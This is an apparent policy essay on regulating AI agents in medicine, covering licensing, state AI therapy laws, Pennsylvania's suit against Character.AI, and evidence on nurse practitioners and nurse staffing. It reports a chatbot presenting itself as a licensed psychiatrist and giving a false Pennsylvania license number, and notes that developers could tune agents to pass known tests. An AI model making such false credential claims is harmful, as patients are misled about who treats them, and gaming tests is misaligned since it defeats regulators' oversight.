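A physician who reads a new guideline is still the same licensee, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The new version may do better on average and still make mistakes that the old one never made. If the board licensed a particular version and required a new test after each substantial change, the agent might stay in use with a known fault while the fix waited for approval. If the board licensed the company and let it update freely, it would soon know little about the agent treating patients. The board could instead retest every new version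 automatically and hold a full review only when the results shifted. It would then have to keep some of the test cases secret, or the developer could tune the agent to pass them.

Many copies of an agent could work at once under one license. Suppose that one prescription renewal in 5,000 causes serious harm. A physician who renews 5,000 prescriptions a year would seriously harm one patient, and an agent that renews 500,000 would harm a hundred. The risk to each patient is the same, but no board is used to a single licensee with a hundred serious injuries a year. A board would have to judge the agent by its rate of harm, so it would need to know the total number of cases as well as the complaints.

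The agent's errors would also resemble one another. If it fails to check one patient's overdue blood test, it will probably fail to check the next patient's too. This pattern is easier to find than a hundred unrelated mistakes by a hundred doctors, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once. But suspending the agent would be more disruptive than suspending a physician, whose few thousand patients have to find someone else. Suspending a widely used agent could interrupt care across a state all at once, so a board might hesitate to do it.

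It is hard to measure how much the threat of losing a license deters physicians, because a doctor who behaves well out of fear leaves no record of it. The threat is at least personal, since a physician could lose a career that took more than a decade to build. An AI agent has no career, so the threat would have to deter the company behind it. The company would not want to lose the revenue, but it might treat revocation as a business risk, or close one subsidiary and return with another. The state would therefore have to extend the penalty to the owners and their later products. Even if revocation deterred no one, it would protect patients by taking the agent out of service.

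A licensed agent might be harder to stop than one working under a contract like Utah's. The Court in *Dent* recognized that a person's right to continue in a profession has value and that a state cannot take it away arbitrarily. Boards normally have to give a licensee notice and a hearing. A company with a license would probably claim similar protection.

A license could serve most of its purposes for software, but only if it also bound a company and specified the version, the task and the records the agent must check. Such a license would resemble the permit a state gives a hospital more than a physician's license. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have created licenses and a dedicated board for autonomous AI services. Both legislatures have adjourned for 2026, and Manatt Health did not expect either bill to advance.

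### Laws that keep the title or the role for humans

Title laws restrict what an AI product can call itself. Oregon has prohibited any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026, as Quarles notes. California's AB 489, in force since the same month, covers health professions more broadly. It bars AI developers and deployers from using wording in advertising or products that falsely implies a licensed human is providing the care. The state's licensing boards can enforce it. Both laws address deception and don't regulate the clinical work itself, so an agent that clearly introduces itself as AI could comply with both and still renew prescriptions, if another law allowed it.

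The Illinois therapy law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2025, restricts the work as well. Under it, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an "individual, corporation, or entity may not provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy", including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Nevada passed restrictions the same year. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026, mostly relying on their authority to license mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). By November, Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) counted all seven states' laws as bans.

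The laws differ in what they prohibit and what they allow. Tennessee's is a title law, which targets AI presented as a qualified mental health professional. Colorado and Maine let licensed therapists use AI for support tasks, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients or to draft treatment plans that no therapist reviews. Vermont exempts approved research, as well as medical software that a mental health professional prescribes or recommends. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, points out that the same product can be legal in one state and expose its maker to criminal charges in another.

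| Law | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon nurse-title law | Nonhuman use of nursing titles | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 489 | AI that implies it is a licensed human | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois and Nevada therapy laws | AI used to provide mental health treatment | In force since 2025 |
| Tennessee | AI presented as a mental health professional | In force since July 2026 |
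| Vermont, Maine and Colorado | AI that provides therapy independently | In force since June, July and August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy without a licensed professional | Enacted June 2026; reported start dates differ |
| California AB 1979 | AI that independently performs licensed clinical functions | Takes effect January 2027 |

Many of the therapy laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers do not explicitly market them as therapy, according to Newsday. Some companies that make therapy apps have blocked users in states with bans, while others have changed nothing and are waiting for the law to become clearer. A person who loses access to a therapy app can still describe the same problems to a general chatbot, so the bans may move some conversations to products not designed for treatment.

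California nearly joined the states that restrict AI in therapy. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have required a licensed professional to interpret a mental health questionnaire scored by AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The same day he signed AB 1979, which applies well beyond mental health. It forbids a health facility, clinic or physician's office to use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that requires a professional license, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979*. The July version also prohibited using AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing those functions, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Without that clause, a clinic could have had an unlicensed employee carry out the software's decisions.

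In the renewal case, a California clinic would probably violate AB 1979 if its physician reviewed only a weekly sample of renewals. If she approved each renewal before it went out, the agent would arguably not be acting independently. It is less clear whether AB 1979 covers a software company that has no clinic, although such a company could still be charged with practicing without a license.

The law also requires facilities to take "reasonable steps" to protect clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs their decisions, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The California Hospital Association had objected to an earlier draft that required hospitals to "ensure" this judgment, because it would have made them answerable for clinicians' thinking. The final wording is easier to comply with, but under either version it could be hard to detect a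 clinician who signs everything the software suggests.

By the end of July 2026, 22 states had passed 33 health AI laws out of more than 280 bills, according to Manatt Health. AB 1979 and SB 503, a California law on bias in clinical software, bring the total to at least 35. Only seven of the 33 dealt with the use of AI in clinical care. Others covered insurers' decisions, consumer chatbots and disclosure, and none settled who is liable when an AI tool injures someone.

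### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the role-playing site Character.AI, under the state's existing Medical Practice Act. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie. The site introduced her with the words "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

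The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number.

The state argues that the company itself practiced medicine unlawfully by letting the character present itself as a licensed doctor. Under the Act, a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that any individual was hurt. The Shapiro Administration said it was seeking a preliminary injunction and called the case the first enforcement action of its kind by a governor. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health last updated its tracker, around the end of July.

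The company has some plausible defenses. A user created Emilie, as Dechert notes, and the chatbot claimed a Pennsylvania license only after the investigator asked about one. The company could also argue that the site offers fiction, just as a theater does not practice medicine when an actor plays a doctor. But an actor does not ask audience members about their symptoms and offer them an assessment. The false license number makes the state's case stronger than it would be against a chatbot that only gave medical advice.

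The problem extends beyond one company. Chatbots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when a reporter asked, according to White (2026) in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*. In some of those tests, the reporter had to write the description that made the chatbot play a doctor, which again raises the question of whether the user or the company is responsible for the character.

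If Pennsylvania wins, the decision might rest only on the false claim to a license, and a company could then avoid liability by having its chatbot disclose that it is software. A broader ruling that a company practices medicine when its chatbot assesses a patient would matter far more for the renewal case. The agent in that case never claims to be a doctor, but it decides whether a patient should keep taking two drugs. Under the broader ruling, a deployer offering the same service in Pennsylvania could be practicing medicine without a license, even if no patient had been harmed.

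## What disputes over nurses' and physician assistants' scope of practice showed

Pennsylvania accuses Character Technologies of practicing medicine without a license. Doctors and medical boards made the same charge against nurses in the twentieth century, and lost several of the leading cases. Today nurse practitioners can diagnose and prescribe without a physician in more than half the states. For over fifty years, researchers have compared their patients' outcomes with those of physicians' patients. A legislature deciding how far to trust an AI agent therefore has a precedent, though a limited one because AI agents differ from nurses.

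### From the surgeon's hands to independent practice

Margaret Hatfield, a Kentucky nurse, had given anesthetics to more than 1,200 surgical patients when the State Board of Health argued that she was practicing medicine. A surgeon, Louis Frank, employed her, chose the anesthetic for each patient and directed her during the operation. In *Frank v. South* (1917), Judge Hurt wrote for Kentucky's highest court that practicing medicine means diagnosing an ailment, deciding on a remedy and prescribing it. Hatfield did none of these and acted "as the hands of the physician", so she needed no medical license.

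The obvious objection was that a nurse giving an anesthetic must sometimes use her own judgment while the surgeon is operating. Hurt replied that a nurse with orders to give a drug when the patient's pulse quickens also uses some judgment, and that if this counted as practicing medicine, only physicians could be paid to look after the sick. He added that the legislature had passed the licensing laws to protect the public, not for the special benefit of the professions.

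In California, two physicians sued on behalf of all doctors to stop Dagmar Nelson, a nurse, from giving anesthetics. Chief Justice Waste held in *Chalmers-Francis v. Nelson* (1936) that she neither diagnosed nor prescribed, because she carried out the orders of a surgeon who had the power, and therefore the duty, to direct her. Hatfield and Nelson both won because a physician was making the decisions, so a nurse who wanted to make them herself would need a different argument.

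The nurse practitioner role began in 1965, when Loretta Ford co-founded the first nurse practitioner program at the University of Colorado, according to *Nurse Practitioners Recognized Nationwide During National NP Week*, from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP). Duke University started the first physician assistant program the same year, initially for former Navy medics. Like nurse practitioners, physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, but their profession developed around physician supervision.

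In *Sermchief v. Gonzales* (Welliver, 1983), the Missouri Supreme Court ruled that nurses could take on new work that matched their education and skill, provided they recognized the limits of their knowledge and referred patients whose needs exceeded those limits. The case involved two nurses at a family planning agency who performed pelvic examinations and supplied contraceptives under written orders signed by the agency's physicians. If a nurse found a condition on the physicians' list of warning signs, she referred the patient to a physician. Nobody alleged that either nurse had hurt anyone, but the state's medical board threatened to act against the nurses for practicing medicine and against the physicians for helping them. The court sided with the nurses because Missouri had rewritten its nursing law in 1975, dropping the requirement for direct supervision and leaving the definition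 of nursing open-ended.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly argues that physicians can approve an AI agent's renewals through a protocol written in advance. *Sermchief* supports the idea that written orders can replace a physician's presence. But the Missouri physicians wrote their orders for named nurses, and the orders varied by nurse. The nurses also had their own licenses, under a statute that the legislature had deliberately broadened. A company defending an unlicensed agent would have no such license or statute to cite.

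Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, required participating hospitals to have a physician supervise nurse anesthetists, although that physician could be the operating surgeon. In November 2001 the federal government began letting governors opt their states out after consulting the state medical and nursing boards. Iowa opted out first, and about half the states have now done so. An opt-out removes only the federal requirement, so a state's own law can still require supervision.

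### Authority earned by hours

*Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026) reports that, by AANP's count, 27 states and Washington, D.C., had given nurse practitioners full practice authority by July 2026. Utah was the 27th state. *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (CM&F Group, 2026), a blog post from a company that insures nurses, puts the total at about 30. It includes states that grant "some form" of independence, such as New Jersey, where a new law covers only primary care and behavioral health.

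Several states make nurse practitioners gain experience before they can work alone.

| State | Experience required | What the nurse practitioner may then do |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 3,600 hours | Practice without a written agreement with a physician |
| New Jersey | More than 5,000 hours | Practice and prescribe independently in primary care and behavioral health |
| Oklahoma | 6,240 hours of supervised prescribing | Prescribe without a physician's signature |
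| California | At least three years at a first tier limited to settings such as hospitals and clinics | Practice independently in any setting |

Governor Kathy Hochul extended New York's temporary rule in May 2026 until July 2030, according to Dermatology Times' *New York Extends Nurse Practitioner Independent Practice Authority Through 2030* (2026). The thresholds differ so much that legislators probably settled them by bargaining. If there were good evidence about when a nurse practitioner can safely work alone, the numbers would probably be closer together.

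Physician assistants have moved toward independent practice more slowly than nurse practitioners. AAPA (2026), their national association, counted more than 30 state legislative wins by late August. But a New York proposal to let them practice independently after 8,000 hours failed this year, and Holland & Knight (2026) cites opposition from physicians' groups as a likely reason. Those groups argued that physician assistants, unlike nurse practitioners, have always worked in teams under a physician.

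Missouri, where the nurses won in 1983, still ties nurse practitioners to physicians through collaboration agreements. The text of a 2026 Missouri bill, SB 1672, which appears in NCSBN's *Legislative Update* (2026), would let other professionals do work that overlaps with medicine only while a physician remains "the primary and responsible party". (NCSBN is the National Council of State Boards of Nursing.)

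### Trials in primary care

The first large test took place in a suburban practice in Burlington, Ontario. Walter Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,600 families either to the practice's two family physicians or to two nurse practitioners working with them, and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974. After a year, the two groups had similar death rates and similar physical, social and emotional health. Reviewers who did not know who had treated the patient judged 69% of care episodes adequate in the nurse practitioner group and 66% in the physician group. The nurse practitioners handled about two-thirds of their visits without consulting a physician.

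Mary Mundinger and colleagues ran a stricter comparison in New York, published in *JAMA* in 2000. They randomly assigned 1,316 patients, most of them Hispanic and many on Medicaid, to nurse practitioners or physicians for primary care after an emergency or urgent care visit. The nurse practitioners had the same authority as the physicians to prescribe, refer and admit patients. Six months later, the researchers found no significant difference in patients' reported health or in how well their diabetes or asthma was controlled. Among patients with high blood pressure, those who saw nurse practitioners had slightly lower diastolic readings (82 versus 85 mmHg).

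In 2018 Miranda Laurant and colleagues pooled 18 randomized trials for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. They concluded that nurses who replace primary care doctors probably achieve similar or better health outcomes. Somewhat fewer patients died under nurses' care, but the estimate was also compatible with no difference. Consultations with nurses were longer, and patients were slightly more satisfied.

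These trials are good evidence that trained nurses can handle much of primary care, but weaker evidence about rare harms. Most of them followed patients for a year or less, and according to an earlier version of the Cochrane review, only one of its trials was large enough to establish that nurses' and doctors' care were equivalent.

### Anesthesia

No one has run a comparable randomized trial in anesthesia, and the best-known studies disagree. Jeffrey Silber and colleagues published a study in *Anesthesiology* in 2000 of about 217,000 Medicare patients who had general or orthopedic surgery in Pennsylvania. After adjusting for differences in patients' conditions and hospitals, they found 2.5 more deaths per thousand patients within 30 days when no anesthesiologist had personally given or directed the anesthetic.

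But the study did not compare nurses working under a physician with nurses working alone, since another physician, such as the surgeon, could have been supervising. Anesthesia itself also usually kills far fewer than 2.5 patients per thousand. The researchers suggested that anesthesiologists help save patients who develop complications after surgery. That is plausible, but hospitals with more anesthesiologists may also have better intensive care or more experienced surgeons, and billing records can only partly adjust for this.

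In *Health Affairs* in 2010, Brian Dulisse and Jerry Cromwell examined about 481,000 hospital stays between 1999 and 2005, a period in which 14 states opted out of Medicare's rule that physicians supervise nurse anesthetists. Deaths and complications did not rise in those states. The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists paid for the study, which is a reason to read it carefully but doesn't make it wrong. A larger weakness is that the opt-outs changed practice only modestly. If most nurse anesthetists went on working as before, even a real danger from working unsupervised would barely show in a state's averages.

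In a 2014 Cochrane review, Sharon Lewis and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether physicians or nurses give anesthesia more safely.

### Veterans Affairs emergency departments

The most careful recent study, *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022), favors physicians. It examined 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 Veterans Health Administration emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020. The agency had allowed its nurse practitioners to work without supervision in every state since December 2016.

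Chan and Chen could not simply compare outcomes, because nurse practitioners saw younger and healthier patients than physicians did. Nurse practitioners' patients spent 120 minutes in the emergency department on average, against 175 for physicians' patients, and 0.8% later had a preventable hospitalization, against 1.4%. Chan and Chen instead compared patients who came to the same department at similar times, and measured how outcomes changed with the number of nurse practitioners on duty. Departments set shifts months ahead, and patients do not know who is working, so when more nurse practitioners are on duty, a patient is more likely to see one for reasons unrelated to how sick the patient is. Dividing the change in outcomes by the change in the chance of seeing a nurse practitioner gives the effect of being treated by one.

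The results were the opposite of what the simple comparison showed. Nurse practitioners lengthened the visit by 11% and raised its cost by 7%. Preventable hospitalizations over the next 30 days rose by 20% of their average rate, or roughly one extra per 400 patients. Chan and Chen found no significant effect on deaths, but their estimate is consistent with anything from about one fewer death per 300 patients to one more per 900.

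Nurse practitioners also ordered more scans and sought more specialist advice, as would be expected if they were less certain. The gap in cost and length of stay was smaller for patients with fewer and milder conditions, and some of the gaps narrowed as clinicians gained experience. Individual clinicians differed far more than the two professions did. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time.

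*Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* reports that the Emergency Nurses Association objected to the study's methods when the first version appeared in 2022. The *American Economic Review* has since published the study, and the American Medical Association (AMA) now cites it in its campaign against wider scope of practice. Chan was more cautious than the campaign in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, an AMA interview by Smith. He called a professional title "a coarse signal of productivity" and said that the findings might not apply to primary care.

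### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the two bodies of evidence comes from differences in the patients studied. Someone who sees a nurse practitioner about previously diagnosed high blood pressure can come back next week. In an emergency department, the problem could be anything, and the clinician has to decide within hours whether to send the patient home. The findings are consistent if nurse practitioners do about as well as physicians on routine problems and somewhat worse on complicated, urgent ones.

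Mundinger's trial had only 1,316 patients altogether, so it could have missed an effect as large as the one in the veterans' hospitals. With preventable hospitalizations at about 1.3%, a trial would need roughly 33,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase.

Supervision differed too. The nurse practitioners in Burlington had physicians down the hall. Chan and Chen cite a study of primary care for veterans by Janet Currie and Jonathan Zhang, which found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than physicians. During the period studied, most of them worked under a physician's oversight. The study can therefore support the claim that the team is safe, but it is weaker evidence about care without that oversight.

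### Britain's physician associates

Britain introduced physician associates and anaesthesia associates in the early 2000s to do some of doctors' work after much shorter training. Their numbers grew quickly in the past decade, and so did doctors' opposition. Emily Chesterton, 30, died of a blood clot in her lungs in 2022 after a physician associate saw her twice and missed it. Her family said she had believed she was seeing a doctor.

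The government asked Gillian Leng, a former head of England's clinical guidelines agency, to review the roles of physician associates and anaesthesia associates. *The Leng review* (2025) found that the research was limited, mostly of low quality and inconclusive. There was no compelling evidence that physician associates in primary care were either safe or unsafe. Coroners had named physician associates in more warnings about preventable deaths than expected, but hospitals had recorded fewer "never events" involving them, such as operating on the wrong part of the body, than expected. There was no published research on the safety of anaesthesia associates.

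Even the favorable studies had limitations. Most of the hospital studies compared physician associates with doctors in their second year after medical school, not with senior doctors. Doctors also told the review that supervisors regularly caught potential errors before they reached the patient. If so, a low rate of harm partly reflects the supervisors' work and would not predict what happens without them. The results from Utah's first phase have the same limitation, because a physician approves every renewal.

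Leng recommended keeping the roles but limiting them. Physician associates should be renamed "physician assistants" and work in hospitals for two years before moving to primary care (Gault, 2025, *Government accepts all physician associate review recommendations*). They should not see "undifferentiated" patients, whose problems no one has yet assessed. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, called the review an "inadequate response" to a safety scandal (Ireland, 2025, *PAs and AAs 'should be renamed assistants'*). Health Secretary Streeting (2025) accepted all 18 recommendations the day the review came out.

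Carrying out the Leng Review's recommendations has taken longer. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had already begun regulating both roles in December 2024, with a two-year transition, according to CMS's *The Leng Review*. The Royal College of Physicians has asked its members to comment on a draft clinical protocol. Fitness to Practise News' *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a High Court judge was considering whether a legal challenge to the changes could go ahead. American physician assistants have moved the other way on the job title, and increasingly call themselves physician associates.

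The British dispute is relevant to AI agents mainly because hospitals and clinics began filling doctors' posts with associates about twenty years before the government asked for the evidence. By then, thousands of people had built careers in the roles, and few of the records needed to judge the roles existed. Leng recommended, among other things, that safety systems record which staff group treated the patient, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Government accepts PA review recommendations*. Recording whether an AI agent handled a case would be just as useful, and much easier to start now than later.

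### Boards run by the profession

When physicians object to wider scope of practice, they are also objecting to competition. The U.S. Supreme Court considered an example from dentistry in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* in 2015. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained that kiosks and salons were whitening teeth at low prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. Few of the complaints mentioned harm to customers. The sellers left the market, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the board with violating antitrust law.

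State agencies are normally immune from antitrust charges. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the market. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that states had long put practitioners on licensing boards and had always treated those boards as part of the state.

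Teladoc, which offers doctor's visits by phone and video, sued the Texas Medical Board in 2015 over a rule that generally required an in-person examination before a doctor could prescribe. A federal judge blocked the rule while the case went on, and Teladoc dropped the suit after Texas changed its law in 2017. A company with an AI agent could bring a similar suit against a board of physicians that shut it out of a state.

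A board with a stake in the outcome can still be right, however. Practicing clinicians often understand how patients get hurt better than the officials who supervise them. Utah's Medical Licensing Board has an interest in keeping prescribing for physicians, but its clinical objection to the renewal pilot was sound. Advocates for nurse practitioners have interests too. According to NCSBN (2026), the federal government's $50 billion rural health fund scores states partly on their nurse practitioner laws, using the American Association of Nurse Practitioners' own map.

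Because Utah's Board only advises, its members can point out dangers without a veto over competitors. This would work better if officials had to answer the Board's clinical objections with evidence.

### Who pays when the physician steps back

A physician who supervises a nurse practitioner can be sued over the nurse's mistakes. Benjamin McMichael, Barbara Safriet and Peter Buerhaus used a federal database of malpractice payments from 1999 to 2012 to test whether physicians' liability changes when a state loosens its supervision rules. They reported in *Medical Care Research and Review* that less restrictive laws reduced payments on behalf of physicians by as much as 31%.

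Some of the liability probably moves to nurse practitioners when they practice independently. CM&F Group warns them that they may be the only defendant, though it sells insurance against that risk. Jeffrey Brock and colleagues found in 2017 that insurers made one or two malpractice payments a year per thousand nurse practitioners, compared with 11 to 19 per thousand physicians. Physicians take on riskier work, and patients' lawyers may have preferred to sue the supervising physician, so these rates don't show that nurse practitioners are ten times safer. The study's database also records only payments made for named practitioners, so a payment may not appear if a hospital settles the claim in its own name.

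Removing physician supervision matters less to a patient as long as the nurse practitioner has a license, insurance and a legal duty of care. When an AI agent does the work without a physician, no other person automatically takes on those obligations, so a state has to decide in advance that the deployer or the developer will pay for harm to patients.

### What carries over to AI agents

Some proposals would license AI agents much as states license nurse practitioners. Widening authority in stages suits AI agents well. Utah already does this with AI, and a British government commission recommended "L plates", the signs that learner drivers display, for new healthcare AI in September 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *UK review recommends 'L plates' for new healthcare AIs* (2026).

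But the stages need different requirements for an AI agent. A nurse practitioner who works 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years, sees many of her patients again and learns which decisions went wrong. Doctronic's agent could pass 250 reviews in a drug group without anyone finding out what happened to the patients. In the renewal case, the harm appeared three weeks later, so a same-day review would have missed it. A better test would count patients whose health someone had followed for at least the length of the prescription.

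Limits on the type of patient are harder to apply to AI agents. Under Leng's rule, a renewal looks like suitable work for a less trained practitioner because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. But the woman in the renewal case had developed a new problem that nobody had assessed, which made her an undifferentiated patient with respect to that problem, and the agent had no way to detect this.

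Comparing outcomes should be easier with software than it was with nurses. A state could require a company to send eligible patients at random to the agent or to a physician and then check hospital records, rather than rely on chance differences in scheduling, as Chan and Chen did. The trial would still need tens of thousands of patients to detect a moderate rise in hospitalizations, far more than the roughly 1,250 in the first two phases of Doctronic's original agreement. A widely used agent could reach tens of thousands quickly. The trial would also have to count people who, without the agent, might not get their prescriptions renewed at all.

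The results of a trial would apply only to the AI agent tested. Studying some nurse practitioners helps researchers understand others because they share a nursing license, graduate training and a national exam. Two AI agents may have nothing in common except the task, so researchers would learn little about Legion's agent from a good trial of Doctronic's.

An agent lacks a nurse practitioner's bedside training and has no license that can be revoked. In the renewal case, Utah would have let a nurse practitioner renew both drugs without a physician. But she could have ordered a potassium test, and she would have been personally accountable for skipping it. Nurse practitioners won independence partly by accepting that kind of accountability.

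Finally, people's errors are more independent of one another than those of copies of one agent. The 156 nurse practitioners in the veterans' study differed widely, so a department could give a weak one easier cases or a stronger colleague to work with. It couldn't do this with identical copies of an agent. Shared blind spots can also make a second check less effective. If an agent misses one dangerous renewal in 20, and a reviewing physician misses one in 20 for unrelated reasons, together they would miss only one in 400. But if both work from a file that lacks the latest blood test, the physician will tend to miss the same cases as the agent, and the combined rate could stay close to one in 20.

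## Nurse staffing ratios, patient deaths and what an AI agent could replace

In a hospital, a registered nurse often provides the second check on a doctor's decision. She gives the prescribed drug, sees the patient again an hour later and calls the doctor if something looks wrong. How much she notices depends partly on the staffing ratio, the number of patients each nurse looks after. For more than twenty years, researchers have measured how this ratio relates to patients' deaths. None of the main studies involved AI, but they are the best evidence available on what a hospital might lose if it used AI agents to manage with fewer nurses.

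### Patients per nurse in Pennsylvania and Europe

*Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) combined the records of 232,342 surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals with a survey of 10,184 nurses. Each hospital's staffing ratio was the average number of patients its nurses reported caring for on their last shift. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age, type of surgery and chronic illnesses, and for the hospitals' size, teaching role and technology. For each additional patient per nurse, a patient's odds of dying within 30 days of admission were 7% higher, with a margin of error from 3% to 12%.

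The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. If each added patient multiplies the odds by 1.07, going from four patients per nurse to eight multiplies them by 1.07 to the fourth power, or about 1.31. If 2% of patients die when nurses have four patients each, the odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 1.31 gives 0.0267, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.6%, or six more deaths per 1,000 patients.

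Aiken and colleagues' own estimate was five additional deaths per 1,000 surgical patients when nurses had eight patients each instead of four. The 2% death rate was the average for all the hospitals, most of which had more than four patients per nurse, so their model put the rate at four patients somewhat below 2%. Across Pennsylvania, the difference between the two ratios would amount to roughly 1,000 deaths in 20 months.

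The European project RN4CAST later used much the same method. In *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2014) studied 422,730 surgical patients in 300 hospitals. The average ratio ranged from 5.2 patients per nurse in Norway to 12.7 in Spain. They again found about 7% higher odds of death for each added patient per nurse, and 7% lower odds for every additional 10% of nurses with a bachelor's degree.

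The European figure depended heavily on statistical adjustment. When the researchers accounted only for differences between countries, the association between staffing and deaths was close to zero. The 7% appeared after they also accounted for the nurses' education, how sick the patients were and the type of hospital. This may be because large teaching hospitals employ more nurses and also take the sickest patients, which would hide the benefit of the extra nurses until the researchers adjusted for these differences. But an estimate that changes this much when researchers add some variables might change again if they could add others. In Pennsylvania, adjustment instead lowered the estimate from 14% to 7%.

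### Comparing a hospital with itself

Hospitals with more nurses may also have better doctors or newer equipment, and researchers can't adjust for every such difference. They can avoid this problem by comparing patients who happened to be in the same hospital on well-staffed or poorly staffed days.

In *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011) studied 197,961 admissions to one large academic hospital. The hospital used software to set target nursing hours for each shift based on patients' needs. A patient's risk of death was 2% higher for each shift they experienced that fell at least eight nursing hours below target, the equivalent of one missing nurse. It was 4% higher for each shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges, which take up nurses' time.

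These effects add up. About a third of patients were on units with three or more short shifts, which would raise their risk of death by about 6%. The effects also appeared in a hospital whose death rate was 39% lower than its mix of patients would predict. However, the researchers could not tell which patients had asked not to be resuscitated. If managers sent fewer nurses to units with many such patients, short shifts would look more dangerous than they were.

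An English study, *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, followed 138,133 patients on general wards. Each day with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average was associated with a 3% higher risk of death, so five such days in a row would correspond to a risk about 16% higher.

*Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026) examined 77,289 admissions to 82 Japanese wards. Understaffing during the day was associated with more deaths and readmissions, but understaffing in the evening and at night was not. Doctors make most treatment decisions during the day, so a missing nurse may matter more then. Night staffing may also vary too little for the study to detect an effect. If other hospitals have the same pattern, an AI system that monitors patients overnight might save fewer lives than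 its buyers expect.

A 2025 study of 183,085 patients in Catalonia, *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, reports a far larger effect. Patients who had more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed were 59% less likely to die than other patients. Staffing alone probably doesn't explain a difference this large. The researchers divided the hours available by the hours required, and sicker patients require more hours. Severe illness can therefore lower a patient's measured staffing coverage while also raising her risk of death. Needleman and colleagues reduced this problem by including the target hours in their model.

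### Replacing nurses with assistants

A hospital that buys an AI agent may keep the same number of workers at the bedside but replace some registered nurses with cheaper staff. A 2017 RN4CAST study of 275,519 surgical patients in 188 hospitals across six European countries examined skill mix, the share of a ward's nursing staff who are registered nurses. Each 10-point rise in that share was associated with 11% lower odds of death, after adjustment for the total number of staff.

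The average ward had six nursing staff for every 25 patients, and four of the six were registered nurses. Replacing one nurse with an assistant would cut the nurses' share from 67% to 50%. The researchers calculated that this would raise the odds of death by 21%. Like the 2014 study, this one compared different hospitals at one point in time, so it does not establish what would happen if a particular hospital made the change.

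The English study of general wards partly supports the finding. Both unusually low and unusually high numbers of assistants were associated with more deaths. Wards may call in extra assistants when they are short of nurses or have patients who need a lot of care, which would explain part of the link between high numbers and deaths. Assistants also need direction, so each one takes some of a nurse's time.

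The 21% figure for nursing assistants should not be applied to AI agents, which can draw on more pharmacology than most nurses know but cannot lift a patient. A nurse may still have to check an agent's work as she checks an assistant's, and if checking takes as much time as the agent saves, the ward gains no nursing time. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute based partly on focus groups with nurses, describes a composite nurse who spends much of her shift correcting AI-written chart summaries and orders.

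### Legal minimums in Queensland and California

Governments can limit how many patients a hospital assigns to each nurse, and the results are a more direct test of whether staffing affects deaths. In July 2016, Queensland, Australia, set limits for general adult wards in 27 public hospitals. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021) describes the limits as an average of four patients per nurse on morning and afternoon shifts and seven at night.

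*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that had no limits, before the change and two years later. The odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals with limits and rose by 7% in the others, though the rise could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that the limits had prevented 145 deaths, and that shorter stays and fewer readmissions had saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

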